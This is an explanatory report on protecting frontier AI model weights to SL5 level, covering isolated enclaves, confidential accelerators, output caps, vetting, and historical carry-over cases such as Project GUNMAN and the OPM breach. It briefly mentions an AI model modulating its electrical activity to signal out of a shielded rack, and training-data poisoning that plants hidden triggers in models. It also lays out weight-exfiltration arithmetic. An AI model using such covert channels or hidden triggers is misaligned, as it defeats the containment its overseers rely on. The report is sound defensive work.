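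The SL5 Network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each Weight Enclave must be in a single building, and a developer may not connect two of them by network. If the developer needs to send more data out of a Weight Enclave than the outbound limit allows, staff have to carry the data on encrypted physical media.

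Thiergart and colleagues accept that their ban on direct links may make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. They speculate that some kinds of training could work if staff carried the updates between sites once a day. They also leave open whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a capable state, even with several encryptors.

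### What code can run near the weights

Machines in a Weight Enclave run only programs on an approved list. Before a program joins the list, its developer tests it and signs it cryptographically, and the machines check the signature. The draft prohibits interactive coding inside the enclave, so a researcher can't open a session where the weights are stored and try things out.

A researcher who wants to change the training code would write the change on the wider SL5 Network and try it on a smaller, less sensitive model. Once the code was tested and signed, it would go into the Weight Enclave, and the researcher would get back a summary of the results. This is slower than the way many researchers work now. RAND noted in 2024 that popular debugging and interpretability tools give their users full access to the weights, which fails even its SL3 benchmark.

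The draft sets looser rules for the wider network, mainly because AI models are expected to do much of the research. Models would write and run experiments faster than people could review the code, so it runs without full human review on confined machines with few privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves.

Data from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens it for malicious content, such as training examples designed to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

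### Buildings based on intelligence facilities

The building rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The draft uses a subset of these rules, which depends on whether the developer is defending against only the theft of weights or also sabotage and the theft of research. Any system that can reach protected information must be in a Red Zone, a hardened area built to these rules. Black Zones have no network path to protected information and can be in the same building.

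A Red Zone is closed on every side, including the floor and ceiling, and has no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors where the system checks one person at a time. Shielding and a separately conditioned power supply keep electronic signals from leaking out, since an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from a computer's radio emissions or power use. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment.

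Racks that process the protected weights also need their own shielding, specified at 100 decibels, which reduces the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. The shielding also protects against a less familiar risk described in the draft, that an AI model could alter its own electrical activity to send messages out.

A private developer can't get a government agency to certify the building in the usual way, so the draft lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager do it. The draft leaves open whether this self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

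### Protecting the weights inside the chips

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. As Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, methods of computing on encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models need.

In an ordinary server, a host computer loads programs onto the AI chips (called accelerators) and can read their memory, so an intruder who controls the host can copy the weights from the chips. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that keep the weights safe even when an intruder controls the host.

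When such an accelerator starts, it uses keys built into its hardware to check that its manufacturer signed its firmware. It then produces a signed report of what it loaded (attestation), so another machine can check its state without relying on the host. Before decrypting any weights, the accelerator blocks the host from the memory where they will go. It runs only signed programs and encrypts the results before letting the host collect them. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send to each other.

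Signed programs can still leak data in combination. Suppose one approved program copies data from one part of the chip's memory to another, and a second approved program sends the contents of the second part out as the model's answer. Each is harmless alone, but an intruder who controls the order in which they run could use them to send out weights disguised as answers. The draft suggests two defences. The chip's firmware can refuse any sequence of operations that the developer has not approved, which researchers demonstrated in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. Or the developer can fuse many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak data, alone or together.

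### Staff levels and two-person rules

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and vetting and monitoring get stricter at each level.

| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Ordinary company access at the bottom; a standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
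| SenL-3 | Duty to report foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and their references; duty to give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights; intensive monitoring of their work on protected systems; restrictions after they leave |

The developer screens SenL-1 staff again every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13.

The enclave has separate two-person rules for its rooms and its computers. At least two authorised people must always be present in a Red Zone, and anyone below SenL-5 needs a continuous escort from someone at SenL-5. Sensitive actions on the computers need two people's approval, and a SenL-5 custodian must take part in any operation on the weights. The developer can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone.

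The escort rule may be hard to apply to a research team. Every terminal on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher at SenL-4 would need an escort to work at their desk. In the earlier example of 50 staff with access to the weights, the developer would have to clear most of them to the top level or use some of its most trusted employees as full-time escorts.

Experts consulted for RAND's 2024 report disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. RAND proposes giving more people access through narrow interfaces that let them use a model without being able to copy it.

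According to the draft, a company vetting its own employees can't consult the records a government uses for clearances, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a developer can reach SL5 without government help in vetting.

### What work each design can host

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 has two kinds of protected environment. The first is a completely isolated network, where RAND expects developers to train models and do any research that needs direct access to the weights. The second is a device for running finished models, which RAND compares to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it. RAND's version would hold an entire model, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning, but have no function that outputs the weights.

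The weights would always be either on the isolated network or inside one of the devices. If a developer can't train a model inside the devices, it trains on the isolated network and loads the finished weights into a device there. That device is then the only storage equipment that can leave the network with the weights on it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for a narrower purpose, facilities that only run trained models (inference). The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Information moves between parts with different levels of trust through protocols that have been mathematically proved correct. The software is fixed, and connections and physical access are limited. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency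 response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for most other uses.

| Design | Work inside | Contact with the outside | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard draft (2026) | Training, fine-tuning, interpretability, AI-run experiments, internal use of models | None, apart from screened data coming in and controlled transfers | Draft; needs accelerators that don't yet exist |
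| RAND's isolated network (2024) | Training, and research that needs the weights | At most 50 GB out a month; connections only for critical production needs | RAND said in 2024 that SL5 as a whole was not possible |
| RAND's HSM-like devices (2024) | Running and fine-tuning finished models, including for customers | Queries in, answers out | RAND knew of no existing version |
| RAND's inference data centres (2026) | Running trained models for a few high-stakes users | Limited connections through one-way links | RAND says proven technologies are enough to build one now |

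RAND first held that SL5 was out of reach, then concluded in a newer report that an SL5 facility is possible today. The conclusions differ because the newer report considers a facility that runs one fixed set of software, which is far easier to check than one where researchers constantly change the code. The facility is still a proposal, and RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so nobody has yet shown that it can withstand a real state attack.

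For a developer that already suspects an intruder, the most important difference is where training happens. An inference data centre protects a model only from the day its weights arrive. If the developer trained the model on its old network, the intruder could have copied the weights before then. Only the SL5 Network and RAND's isolated network protect a model from the start of training. Neither is much use for serving millions of customers, so a developer would also need something similar to RAND's HSM-like devices to sell access to its best models, or would have to keep those models for internal use. The draft predicts that keeping models internal will become more attractive as more of their value comes from automated research inside the company.

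### How an output cap limits theft

Both designs for training limit how much data can leave. RAND's limit for SL5 is 50 GB a month out of the isolated network, counting cables, disks and paper together. Several people must approve each removal, and each disk must be too small to hold a hundredth of the weights.

A thief copying 5 TB of model weights at 50 GB a month would need 100 months, more than eight years. But thieves can shrink the weights first. Rounding 16-bit weights to 4 bits cuts the copy to a quarter of its size, and RAND warns that such copies still perform decently. Some models are built from many partly separate expert networks, so RAND suggests that even 25% of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

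RAND's SL5 benchmark also includes everything in SL4, which has a separate limit on continuous connections such as network cables. RAND's example limit is 5% of the weights' size a year, or 250 GB for this model. The time a thief needs to steal the weights depends on which limit applies.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 50 GB a month, by any route | At 250 GB a year, by cable only |
|---|---|---|---|
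| Full copy | 5 TB | 100 months | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy | 1.25 TB | 25 months | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 312.5 GB | About 6 months | 15 months |

So for a model of this size, the SL4 rule is the stricter one for network traffic. A thief who wanted to finish in six months would also have to get disks past the people who approve them.

These times assume that the thief uses the entire outbound allowance, leaving none for the developer's own work. A thief using only a tenth of it to stay hidden would need more than five years to take out the smallest copy in the table.

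Unlike most security controls, the cap still works when an intruder is inside. Passwords, access lists and monitoring all fail if the intruder has a valid account and behaves normally. The cap limits how much data the cable can carry, whoever is sending it, so nobody has to detect the intruder. RAND wants the limit in hardware so that an intruder who controls every computer inside still can't raise it. The intruder could try to replace the hardware, which is one reason for RAND's weekly inspections of equipment on the isolated network for drill holes and swapped cables.

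The SL5 draft instead places its cap between each Weight Enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network. It sets no number, leaving the developer to choose one based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. A tight cap is harder to maintain there because models doing research inside a Weight Enclave have to send their results to the experiments outside. The draft suggests sending only the final answer, without the model's long reasoning, or having the protected model write plans for less capable models outside to carry out.

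RAND expects a cap to stop being workable if developers find ways to make much smaller models dangerous, and Thiergart and colleagues would need other controls if the outputs a developer needs were close to the size of its weights. A cap also does very little to protect ideas. According to RAND's work on research know-how, this knowledge is hard to protect because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people. A description of a new training method might take up one megabyte, so 50,000 of them would fit in 50 GB. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalisation, so that few people or systems hold a complete set of insights.

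The experts RAND interviewed disagreed more about output limits than about most measures. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. Nobody has published a test at a working AI developer that would settle this. The arithmetic supports the first group's view that limits are useful against theft of very large models, but it doesn't show how much a capped enclave would slow research.

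### Which parts have to be new

A developer could meet many of the SL5 requirements by building a Red Zone around its existing cluster and installing an output cap, but any altered firmware would remain in the cluster. Starting clean also requires new roots of trust.

The identity system, the administrators' accounts and their workstations must be new, for the reasons given in the Active Directory method. The signing keys and the machines that build software are just as important in the SL5 design. If only signed code can run, security depends heavily on who can sign it. If the developer signs code with a key from its old network, an intruder who copied that key can get malicious programs approved.

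Some dependencies, such as the door system, are easy to miss because they don't look like part of the computer network. If the mantrap checks badges against the company's usual staff database, someone who controls that database can add a visitor to it. The same risk applies to the system that records vetting results, to cameras and alarms, and to the tools that distribute updates and collect security logs, so the enclave needs its own version of each of these systems.

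The servers, accelerators, network equipment and encryptors also have to be new because of their firmware. New equipment can have problems too, so the draft's supply-chain rules call for checks before use, including X-ray examination, electrical tests and counterfeit detection. RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter and limits purchases to equipment that highly reliable sources, such as the national security community, have vetted and recommended.

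A developer could convert an existing building by rebuilding the walls, power supply and doors to the required standard. However, IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that adding security features at the outset is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting them, and is sometimes the only option.

Some parts of a new enclave will inevitably come from the company's existing environment. Researchers need their training data, at least some of their code and their knowledge of how to train models, and most of the vetted staff will already work for the company.

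### What current hardware cannot do

Much of the enclave uses existing technology. Governments have built shielded rooms for decades, and a developer can buy encryptors, data diodes and slow cables. The biggest gap is in the accelerators.

The draft's example is Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA chips. Blackwell can isolate its memory and verify code, but it relies on a protected area in the host computer's processor for both, so it can't defend itself on its own. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks, such as opening a chip and reading its memory directly. Current products also don't stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak data.

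A developer can't fix this with software. Manufacturers have to design these features into a chip, which takes years, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. The device RAND wants for running models at SL5 is even further away. It would have to keep whole models inside tamper-proof enclosures and still let many copies work together quickly. RAND left open how to share weights between chips and how to stop someone reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning.

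Until better accelerators exist, an enclave has to rely more on everything around the chip. The host computers must be clean, because the chips can't protect the weights from a compromised host. Guards and inspections have to prevent the physical attacks that the chips don't resist, and the output cap has to limit the loss if either of these defenses fails. Building a new enclave is therefore more valuable, because a compromised host would probably expose the weights with present accelerators. With the accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues describe, it would still be a serious problem but wouldn't necessarily expose them.

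## How can an old compromise get into a new enclave?

Any code, data, equipment or person that enters a new enclave from or through the old network could bring the old compromise along. This is called carry-over. It happened to the US military in 2008, on networks it had thought nobody could penetrate.

### The flash drive of 2008

William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that the compromise began when somebody put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malicious code copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected across classified and unclassified systems, from which it could have sent data to servers under foreign control. A Pentagon news article, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, adds that the person was using the drive to move data from the unclassified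 network to the classified one.

The Pentagon called the clean-up Operation Buckshot Yankee. The military banned USB devices, according to CIO Insight's *DoD Confirms Cyber Attack* (2010). In an interview posted by CENTCOM, Lynn said the department had realised it couldn't rely on firewalls and software patches, and had developed a more layered defence.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but some of the troops who worked to contain the infection found that hard to back up, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. If their doubts are justified, the case is in one way more worrying for an enclave, since code that nobody was directing got into classified systems because people needed outside files for their work.

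People in an enclave will need files from the other side too. Besides screening them in a staging area, as in the SL5 draft, the developer can ban removable drives everywhere else and convert files to plain formats before they cross, because a text file has far fewer places to hide a program than an office document. Screening software mostly recognises code that resembles known malicious code, so a state's unpublished tools may still get through. These checks also miss files that are harmful without containing malicious code, such as a configuration file with a subtly wrong line.

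### Administrators' devices and accounts

Administrators can keep links to the old network even when their workstations and accounts are new. An administrator may reuse a password that an intruder has already recorded. The enclave may let staff recover a lost account through their office email, which gives anyone who can read that email a way in. Administrators will also want to copy into the enclave the scripts and settings they have built up over years.

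To cut these links, the developer can issue hardware keys in person, allow account recovery only inside the enclave, and have administrators rewrite their scripts or put them through the same review as any other code. It can then test these measures by giving a security team full control of the old network and asking the team to get an enclave account. If the team fails, the developer can be more confident that the routes the team tried are closed, but the team may have missed others, and an administrator may later make an exception that opens a new one.

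### Source code and the compiler

A developer can review its source code before bringing it into the enclave. But the machines run an executable, which a program called a compiler produces from that source code, and the reviewers have to assume that the compiler translated it faithfully.

A compromise can survive a rebuild from clean source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, describes a compiler altered to do two extra things. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a hidden way in. When it compiled a new copy of itself, it added both alterations to the copy. Thompson could then delete every trace from the compiler's source code, because the executable would put the alterations back each time anyone rebuilt the compiler. A reviewer could read all the source of both programs and find nothing wrong.

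According to Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Paul Karger and Roger Schell described self-maintaining compiler trapdoors before Thompson's lecture, in a 1974 US Air Force study of the Multics operating system. Thompson built one and used it on another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and the group never detected it. He had also altered the tool that people would have used to inspect the executable, so that it hid the change. He later said that the compiler never left Bell Labs.

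A compromised compiler can insert the same malicious code into two otherwise independent builds, so comparing them won't reveal it. For the same reason, rebuilding reviewed code on new machines isn't enough if the compiler is an executable copied from the old network.

Wheeler's reply is a technique called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler to check the suspect one. Call the suspect compiler A. The supplier says that it made A by compiling A's source code with an earlier compiler, P. Call the independent compiler T. The steps are:

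1. Repeat what the supplier says it did, by compiling A's source with P, and check that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler can pass this step, which serves mainly to show that the tester has the right source, settings and libraries.
2. Compile P's source with T. This produces a new version of P.
3. Compile A's source with the new version of P.
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

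If c(source, compiler) stands for the executable that a compiler makes from some source code, the test is whether

c(A's source, c(P's source, T)) = A

The test can succeed even though two different compilers almost never produce identical executables from the same source. The new version of P will differ from the original P as a file, because T compiled it. But both are supposed to do what P's source specifies, so both should turn A's source into exactly the same output. If A contains something that its source does not, the outputs will differ. An altered compiler of Thompson's kind survives only because an altered ancestor compiled it, and T is not one of its ancestors.

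Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in industrial use, and one that was deliberately corrupted. GCC took a good deal of work, and Wheeler thanks a colleague for helping to find out why many attempts that should have succeeded failed.

The proof's most important assumption is that T contains nothing that would affect the result, and the tester needs good reason to believe this. If the same intruder had altered both compilers, the test might not reveal it. A developer whose network may be compromised should therefore get T through a channel that the old network never touched, and run the whole test on new machines. T can be slow and have bugs, and it only has to compile one program, so a small, simple compiler will do, even one that nobody outside has seen. The method also assumes that P's source describes a compiler that always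 gives the same output for the same input, and that T interprets the programming language as P's source requires.

Diverse double-compiling shows that an executable matches its source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. The test also requires the source, and the makers of AI chips may supply some of their compilers only as executables, which only the chip maker can test this way. Thompson also warned that the same trick would work in other programs that handle programs and in hardware microcode, and that it is harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

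Reproducible builds are a related and more common check. A build is reproducible if anyone using the same source, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. Comparing independent builds only works if the program's builds are reproducible, and most software needs work first because builds often record the time or depend on details of the machine. Wheeler found that many organisations hadn't kept enough information to regenerate their own executables. A developer preparing its code for an enclave would have to fix this first, which is useful even if the developer never finds an intruder.

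| Where the malicious code is | Reading the source | Two independent builds | Diverse double-compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the source, under a real engineer's name | May find it | Builds match, no warning | Results match, no warning |
| Added by one compromised build machine | Can't find it | Builds differ | Finds it only if the altered program is the compiler |
| Added by a compiler that every build uses | Can't find it | Builds match, no warning | Results differ, if the second compiler is sound |

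The SolarWinds hackers inserted their code during the build, so independent builds would have been the check most likely to expose it. The top row is the hardest for an AI developer, which has a lot of fast-changing research code. Wheeler also points out that an adversary can write malicious source code that looks harmless. The best defence in that case is to bring less code into the enclave.

### Training data and older models

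An intruder who can write to the old network's storage can alter training data, an attack route listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The altered examples would teach a model a hidden behaviour, such as revealing what it knows when given a particular prompt. When the developer trained the model on that data inside the enclave, its weights would be compromised even though the machines and code were clean.

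For public data, the developer can download a fresh copy from the original source, compare it with the old one, and investigate any unexplained differences. It can also discard data that can't be traced to an origin. Neither step catches data that was altered before publication. Data the company made itself has no outside copy to compare with, so the developer has to rely on the staging area's imperfect screening.

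The enclave's other controls reduce the harm. A model with a hidden trigger can do little until somebody supplies the trigger, and few people can do that inside an isolated network. The risk rises when the developer gives customers access to the finished model.

Older models are a less obvious route. If researchers use last year's model inside the enclave to write code or generate training examples, they bring in whatever an intruder may have trained into it. Internal AI tools can also undo the separation between teams, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's work to another, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note. The cautious choice is to treat an old model's output as outside data and review it. This review becomes impractical if models write most of the enclave's code. The developer would then probably have to accept some risk or retrain the first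 assistant from scratch.

### Equipment ordered through the old network

If staff order servers by office email, an intruder can learn the supplier, delivery address and date. A state could use that information to alter the equipment in transit. The Soviet Union did something similar to the US embassy in Moscow, and the American response, Project GUNMAN, is the closest historical match to replacing the hardware in a suspect environment. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's own history, gives the details.

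In August 1983 the NSA learned that an allied country had found a sophisticated Soviet bug in its embassy's equipment. The NSA proposed replacing all the electronic equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and examining the old equipment at home, and President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. The embassy had no central inventory, and diagrams often didn't match the machines. NSA staff tested and X-rayed each replacement, took it apart to record how it should look, and sealed it in bags that the Soviet Union couldn't replicate. They also put microscopic marks on the staples in the crates. In the spring of 1984 they brought in about ten tons of equipment and removed eleven. The ambassador learned the real purpose from a handwritten note and told his staff they were getting an upgrade.

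On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM electric typewriter and X-rayed the whole machine. A metal bar inside the machine hid circuits that sensed the movement of the parts that positioned the type ball. The implant worked out, with some ambiguity, which characters the typist had pressed and radioed them out in short bursts. Six of the 44 typewriters the NSA had brought back contained implants. Inspectors then found seven more in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. The earliest had reached Moscow in 1976, so the Soviet Union had been reading embassy typing for about eight years.

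An inspection in 1978 had missed the implants. The technician X-rayed only the power supply, assuming any alteration would be there, but the implants of that period ran on batteries. Soviet operators could also switch the implants off remotely when inspectors were around. Many NSA experts expected to find a bug in the cipher machines, not in a typewriter. The swap worked better than searching on site because it took the equipment away from the people who controlled the implants and gave the examiners time.

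The swap was also incomplete, because the embassy needed 250 typewriters and the NSA could get only 50, which went to the most sensitive offices. The seven implants that inspectors later found in Moscow were in typewriters that had not been replaced. An AI developer that can get only half of the new chips it wants would be in a similar position, and would have to choose just as carefully which work stays on the old ones.

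The implants were probably installed while Soviet customs held the typewriters. Nobody could trace the machines afterwards, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years. A developer can do better by ordering through a separate buyer who uses separate devices, varying suppliers, escorting shipments and keeping permanent records of every part. On arrival, it can compare the equipment with a reference sample, as the NSA did. Like a check against a corrupted gold image, this comparison would miss an alteration made to every unit at the factory, because the reference would have it too. X-rays may also miss a small change inside a modern chip.

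Scale is also a problem. The NSA had about 25 people searching eleven tons of equipment. Suppose a developer buys 10,000 servers and can examine 500 of them thoroughly. If somebody altered 100 servers, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If somebody altered only one, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread tampering but miss a careful operation, so the developer should examine every machine that will hold weights or signing keys.

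### Contractors, and the embassy that was bugged as it was built

While the Soviet Union had bugs in the old embassy's typewriters, the United States was building a new embassy nearby, where construction began in 1979. Soviet workers built it with Soviet materials, and American intelligence agencies believed they could neutralise any bugs they found. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compared the site with the Soviet embassy being built in Washington at the same time.

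| | Soviet embassy in Washington | US embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Cast off site by the Soviets, with no US supervision |
| Materials | Inspectors checked everything and often stopped work | Looser inspection, which gave way to the schedule |
| Supervisors | About 30 for 100 workers | 20 to 30 for 600 to 800 workers |
| Plans | Rooms marked only as office space | Nearly every office identified by name |

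The Soviet Union had roughly one supervisor for every three workers, while the United States had one for every 20 to 40. U.S. cameras and perimeter sensors soon stopped working after various "mishaps".

The committee says there were warnings as early as 1979 and signs of extensive bugging by 1982, but construction continued until August 1985. Inspectors then found devices throughout the structure. Some steel reinforcing rods had been altered to act as transmitters, and workers had thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse the scanners, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). The committee concluded that there would always be significant doubt about whether the building could be used for secure work, and recommended demolishing it, although the government had already spent $23 million on the building.

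In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans of the bugging system in the new Moscow embassy building and the devices used. Strauss told him that people would believe the KGB had handed over three-quarters of the bugs and kept the rest back. The disclosure didn't restore trust in the building. That October, Los Angeles Times' *New Embassy in Moscow OKd* had reported that congressional negotiators had agreed to spend $100 million on a second building beside it. The State Department eventually demolished the upper part of the original building and built four new floors and a penthouse, with American materials and a largely American workforce. Contractors needed top secret clearance, and armed guards escorted the materials from Finland. Public business was done on the old lower floors and sensitive work on the new ones. The embassy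 opened in May 2000 and cost more than $370 million.

The new building in Moscow was compromised before anyone moved in because the people it was meant to keep out had made its parts. An AI developer would not hire a rival state to build its enclave, but it will hire builders, electricians, cooling engineers and chip installers, many of whom will have subcontractors it has never met. Vetting the workers, escorting them and supervising the making of critical parts would all have helped in Moscow. These checks would still miss parts altered before supervision began and contractors who pass vetting while working for somebody else. The US contractor in Moscow employed a Soviet émigré as a design engineer, and he went back to the Soviet Union shortly after the project ended. Investigators never settled whether he worked for the KGB.

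### Design documents

Plans for an enclave can help an intruder compromise it even if they contain no malicious code. If the team writes them on the old network, an intruder there can read the layout, the supplier list, the names of the 50 people who will have access and the date of the move. Soviet builders could see from the blueprints in Moscow which rooms were worth bugging. The names may be the most useful part, because an intelligence service could try to recruit those people.

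To keep an intruder from reading its plans, a developer can plan the enclave from the start on devices that have never joined the old network, tell few people, and label rooms by number. The NSA also kept GUNMAN to a small circle. But a developer usually starts discussing an enclave before it decides to build one, probably in office email and chat. If so, it can change the details that aren't yet fixed, such as suppliers, dates and room assignments, and assume that an intruder knows the rest. Security that depends only on a secret floor plan was weak anyway, and the SL5 draft is public.

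### Can vetting find an agent hired years earlier?

In the abstract of his lecture, Thompson suggests that it may be more important "to trust the people who wrote the software" than to trust a statement that the software is clean. Vetting is the main way to decide whom to trust, but it has trouble with an agent who has been in the company for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list candidate placement, in which an adversary gets its own person hired, as a human intelligence route, and their workshop participants rated human intelligence the highest-priority threat.

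Vetting checks a person's record for signs of risk, such as debts, undeclared foreign contacts or lies on a form. It works best on people who were recruited carelessly or have something to hide. But an intelligence service placing an agent can choose someone with a good record, and years of ordinary, competent work then improve it.

The Cold War cases are discouraging. Maneki notes that a spy ring of former US Navy personnel, led by John Walker, passed secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1985 and reportedly helped it decipher more than a million messages. In December 1986 Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy, revealed that he had helped the KGB get access to classified material. The Senate committee found no effective system for detecting such cases, since guards took no polygraph at the end of a tour. These cases are a biased sample because they leave out applicants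 whom vetting turned away and agents whom nobody caught.

Lonetree's case also suggests that a fresh start may last only a few years. The NSA replaced the embassy's electronic equipment in 1984, but by 1987 the committee's worst-case assessment was that the communications equipment must again be presumed compromised. The State Department was preparing a budget request to remove and replace suspect equipment.

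Suppose one of 200 candidates for 50 enclave posts is an agent, and vetting would catch the agent half the time. That detection rate is invented and may be too high. If the developer picked 50 people at random, the agent would get in 25% of the time without vetting and about 13% of the time with it. But an agent would try hard to get a post and might be very good at the job. An agent who is sure to be chosen unless caught would get in 50% of the time. Taking fewer people helps most when an agent can't influence who is picked, which is a reason to choose staff by need rather than by who volunteers.

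So the developer can't rely on vetting to find such an agent, though vetting can make one less likely and remove the easier cases. The developer has to plan for one of the 50 being disloyal, which is why two-person rules and the output cap matter even in an enclave that is otherwise clean. Some rules can also backfire. The Senate committee thought long postings under a ban on social contact with local people had been a serious flaw in the guard programme, and recommended tours of no more than six to nine months. Enclave staff who can't travel freely, discuss their work or take a second job may need similar relief.

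### What has already leaked

The enclave also can't recover knowledge that leaked before it was built. RAND's 2026 report calls this knowledge algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but not insights, which are also in people's memories. Some insights are very small, and workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an overheard phone call could leak one as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models.

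Stolen weights give a thief one model, which works immediately but loses value when the next one arrives. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief goes on to build, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, as a state may. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so an intruder who copied last year's model may have learned part of this year's training method.

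When a developer with 1,000 people moves 50 of them into an enclave, the other 950 still know what they knew before the move. Former employees also still know what they learned, and the experts rated them as a feasible source even for the least capable attackers. Old documents also remain on the old network.

How much this matters depends on how quickly ideas go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a thief who got everything today and nothing afterwards would, after two years, need about eight times as much computing power as the developer to match its performance. The real gap would be smaller, because the thief would also make discoveries and both would read published research. Some ideas also stay valuable for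 many years. But the estimate suggests that an enclave could be worth building even if all the developer's current methods have leaked, provided that the new ones stay inside.

Insights are harder to keep inside the enclave than weights. Researchers in the enclave will eat lunch with the 950 staff outside it, and a short conversation is enough to pass on an idea. Compartmentalisation limits what any one researcher can give away, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the measures needed against capable states to restrict researchers' travel and communication as well. They also accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights to a higher level than its insights. Such a developer could move training into the enclave and leave much of its research on the old network, accepting that an intruder there may continue to read it.

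## What happened when organisations cleaned in place or rebuilt?

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, tried both cleaning its network in place and rebuilding. In 2014 it held background investigation files on millions of people, including holders of security clearances. That spring it evicted an intruder from its network, then began building a replacement. A second intruder remained after the eviction, and OPM abandoned the new network before moving any applications into it. The public record is unusually detailed because Congress and OPM's Inspector General investigated.

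### One eviction and two intruders

The fullest account is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), by the House Oversight Committee's majority staff. Its timeline, which Krebs on Security (2016) sets out, begins on 20 March 2014, when US-CERT, the government's incident response team, told OPM that data was leaving its network.

OPM delayed evicting the intruder, whom the committee calls Hacker X1. It spent two months watching X1's movements with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency, according to CBS News. CISA later advised SolarWinds victims to take a similar approach. But while OPM was watching, X1 took manuals and other sensitive documents that amounted to a map of OPM's systems and their key users, according to a case study by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

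X1 then got close to the background investigation files and put keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' workstations. OPM decided it could not wait any longer. "The risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone," its director of IT security operations, Jeff Wagner, told investigators. In an operation OPM called the Big Bang, the team reset administrator accounts, built new accounts for users whose accounts X1 had taken over, and took compromised systems offline.

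OPM was confident that it had removed X1, but three weeks earlier another intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2014 | X2 logs in as a KeyPoint employee, installs malware and creates a backdoor |
| 27 May 2014 | OPM carries out the Big Bang; X2 stays |
| July to August 2014 | X2 copies background investigation files |
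| December 2014 | The intruders copy 4.2 million personnel records |
| 26 March 2015 | The intruders begin copying fingerprint data |
| 15 April 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of X2 |

X2 had access for 343 days, 323 of them after the Big Bang. All the thefts in the table happened after the Big Bang. The intruders took background files on more than 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them.

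The Big Bang missed X2 because its steps depended on what OPM had found. The team replaced the user accounts it knew X1 had used and disconnected the systems it knew X1 had altered. These apparently did not include X2's contractor account or the system with its backdoor. Resetting every account would have invalidated the stolen password but left the backdoor in place.

The committee concluded that two-factor authentication for remote logins, which federal rules had long required, would have stopped the intruder's continued access. This is convincing for the login on 7 May, because a stolen password would not have been enough. It is less clear that adding a second factor afterwards would have shut out an intruder who already had a backdoor.

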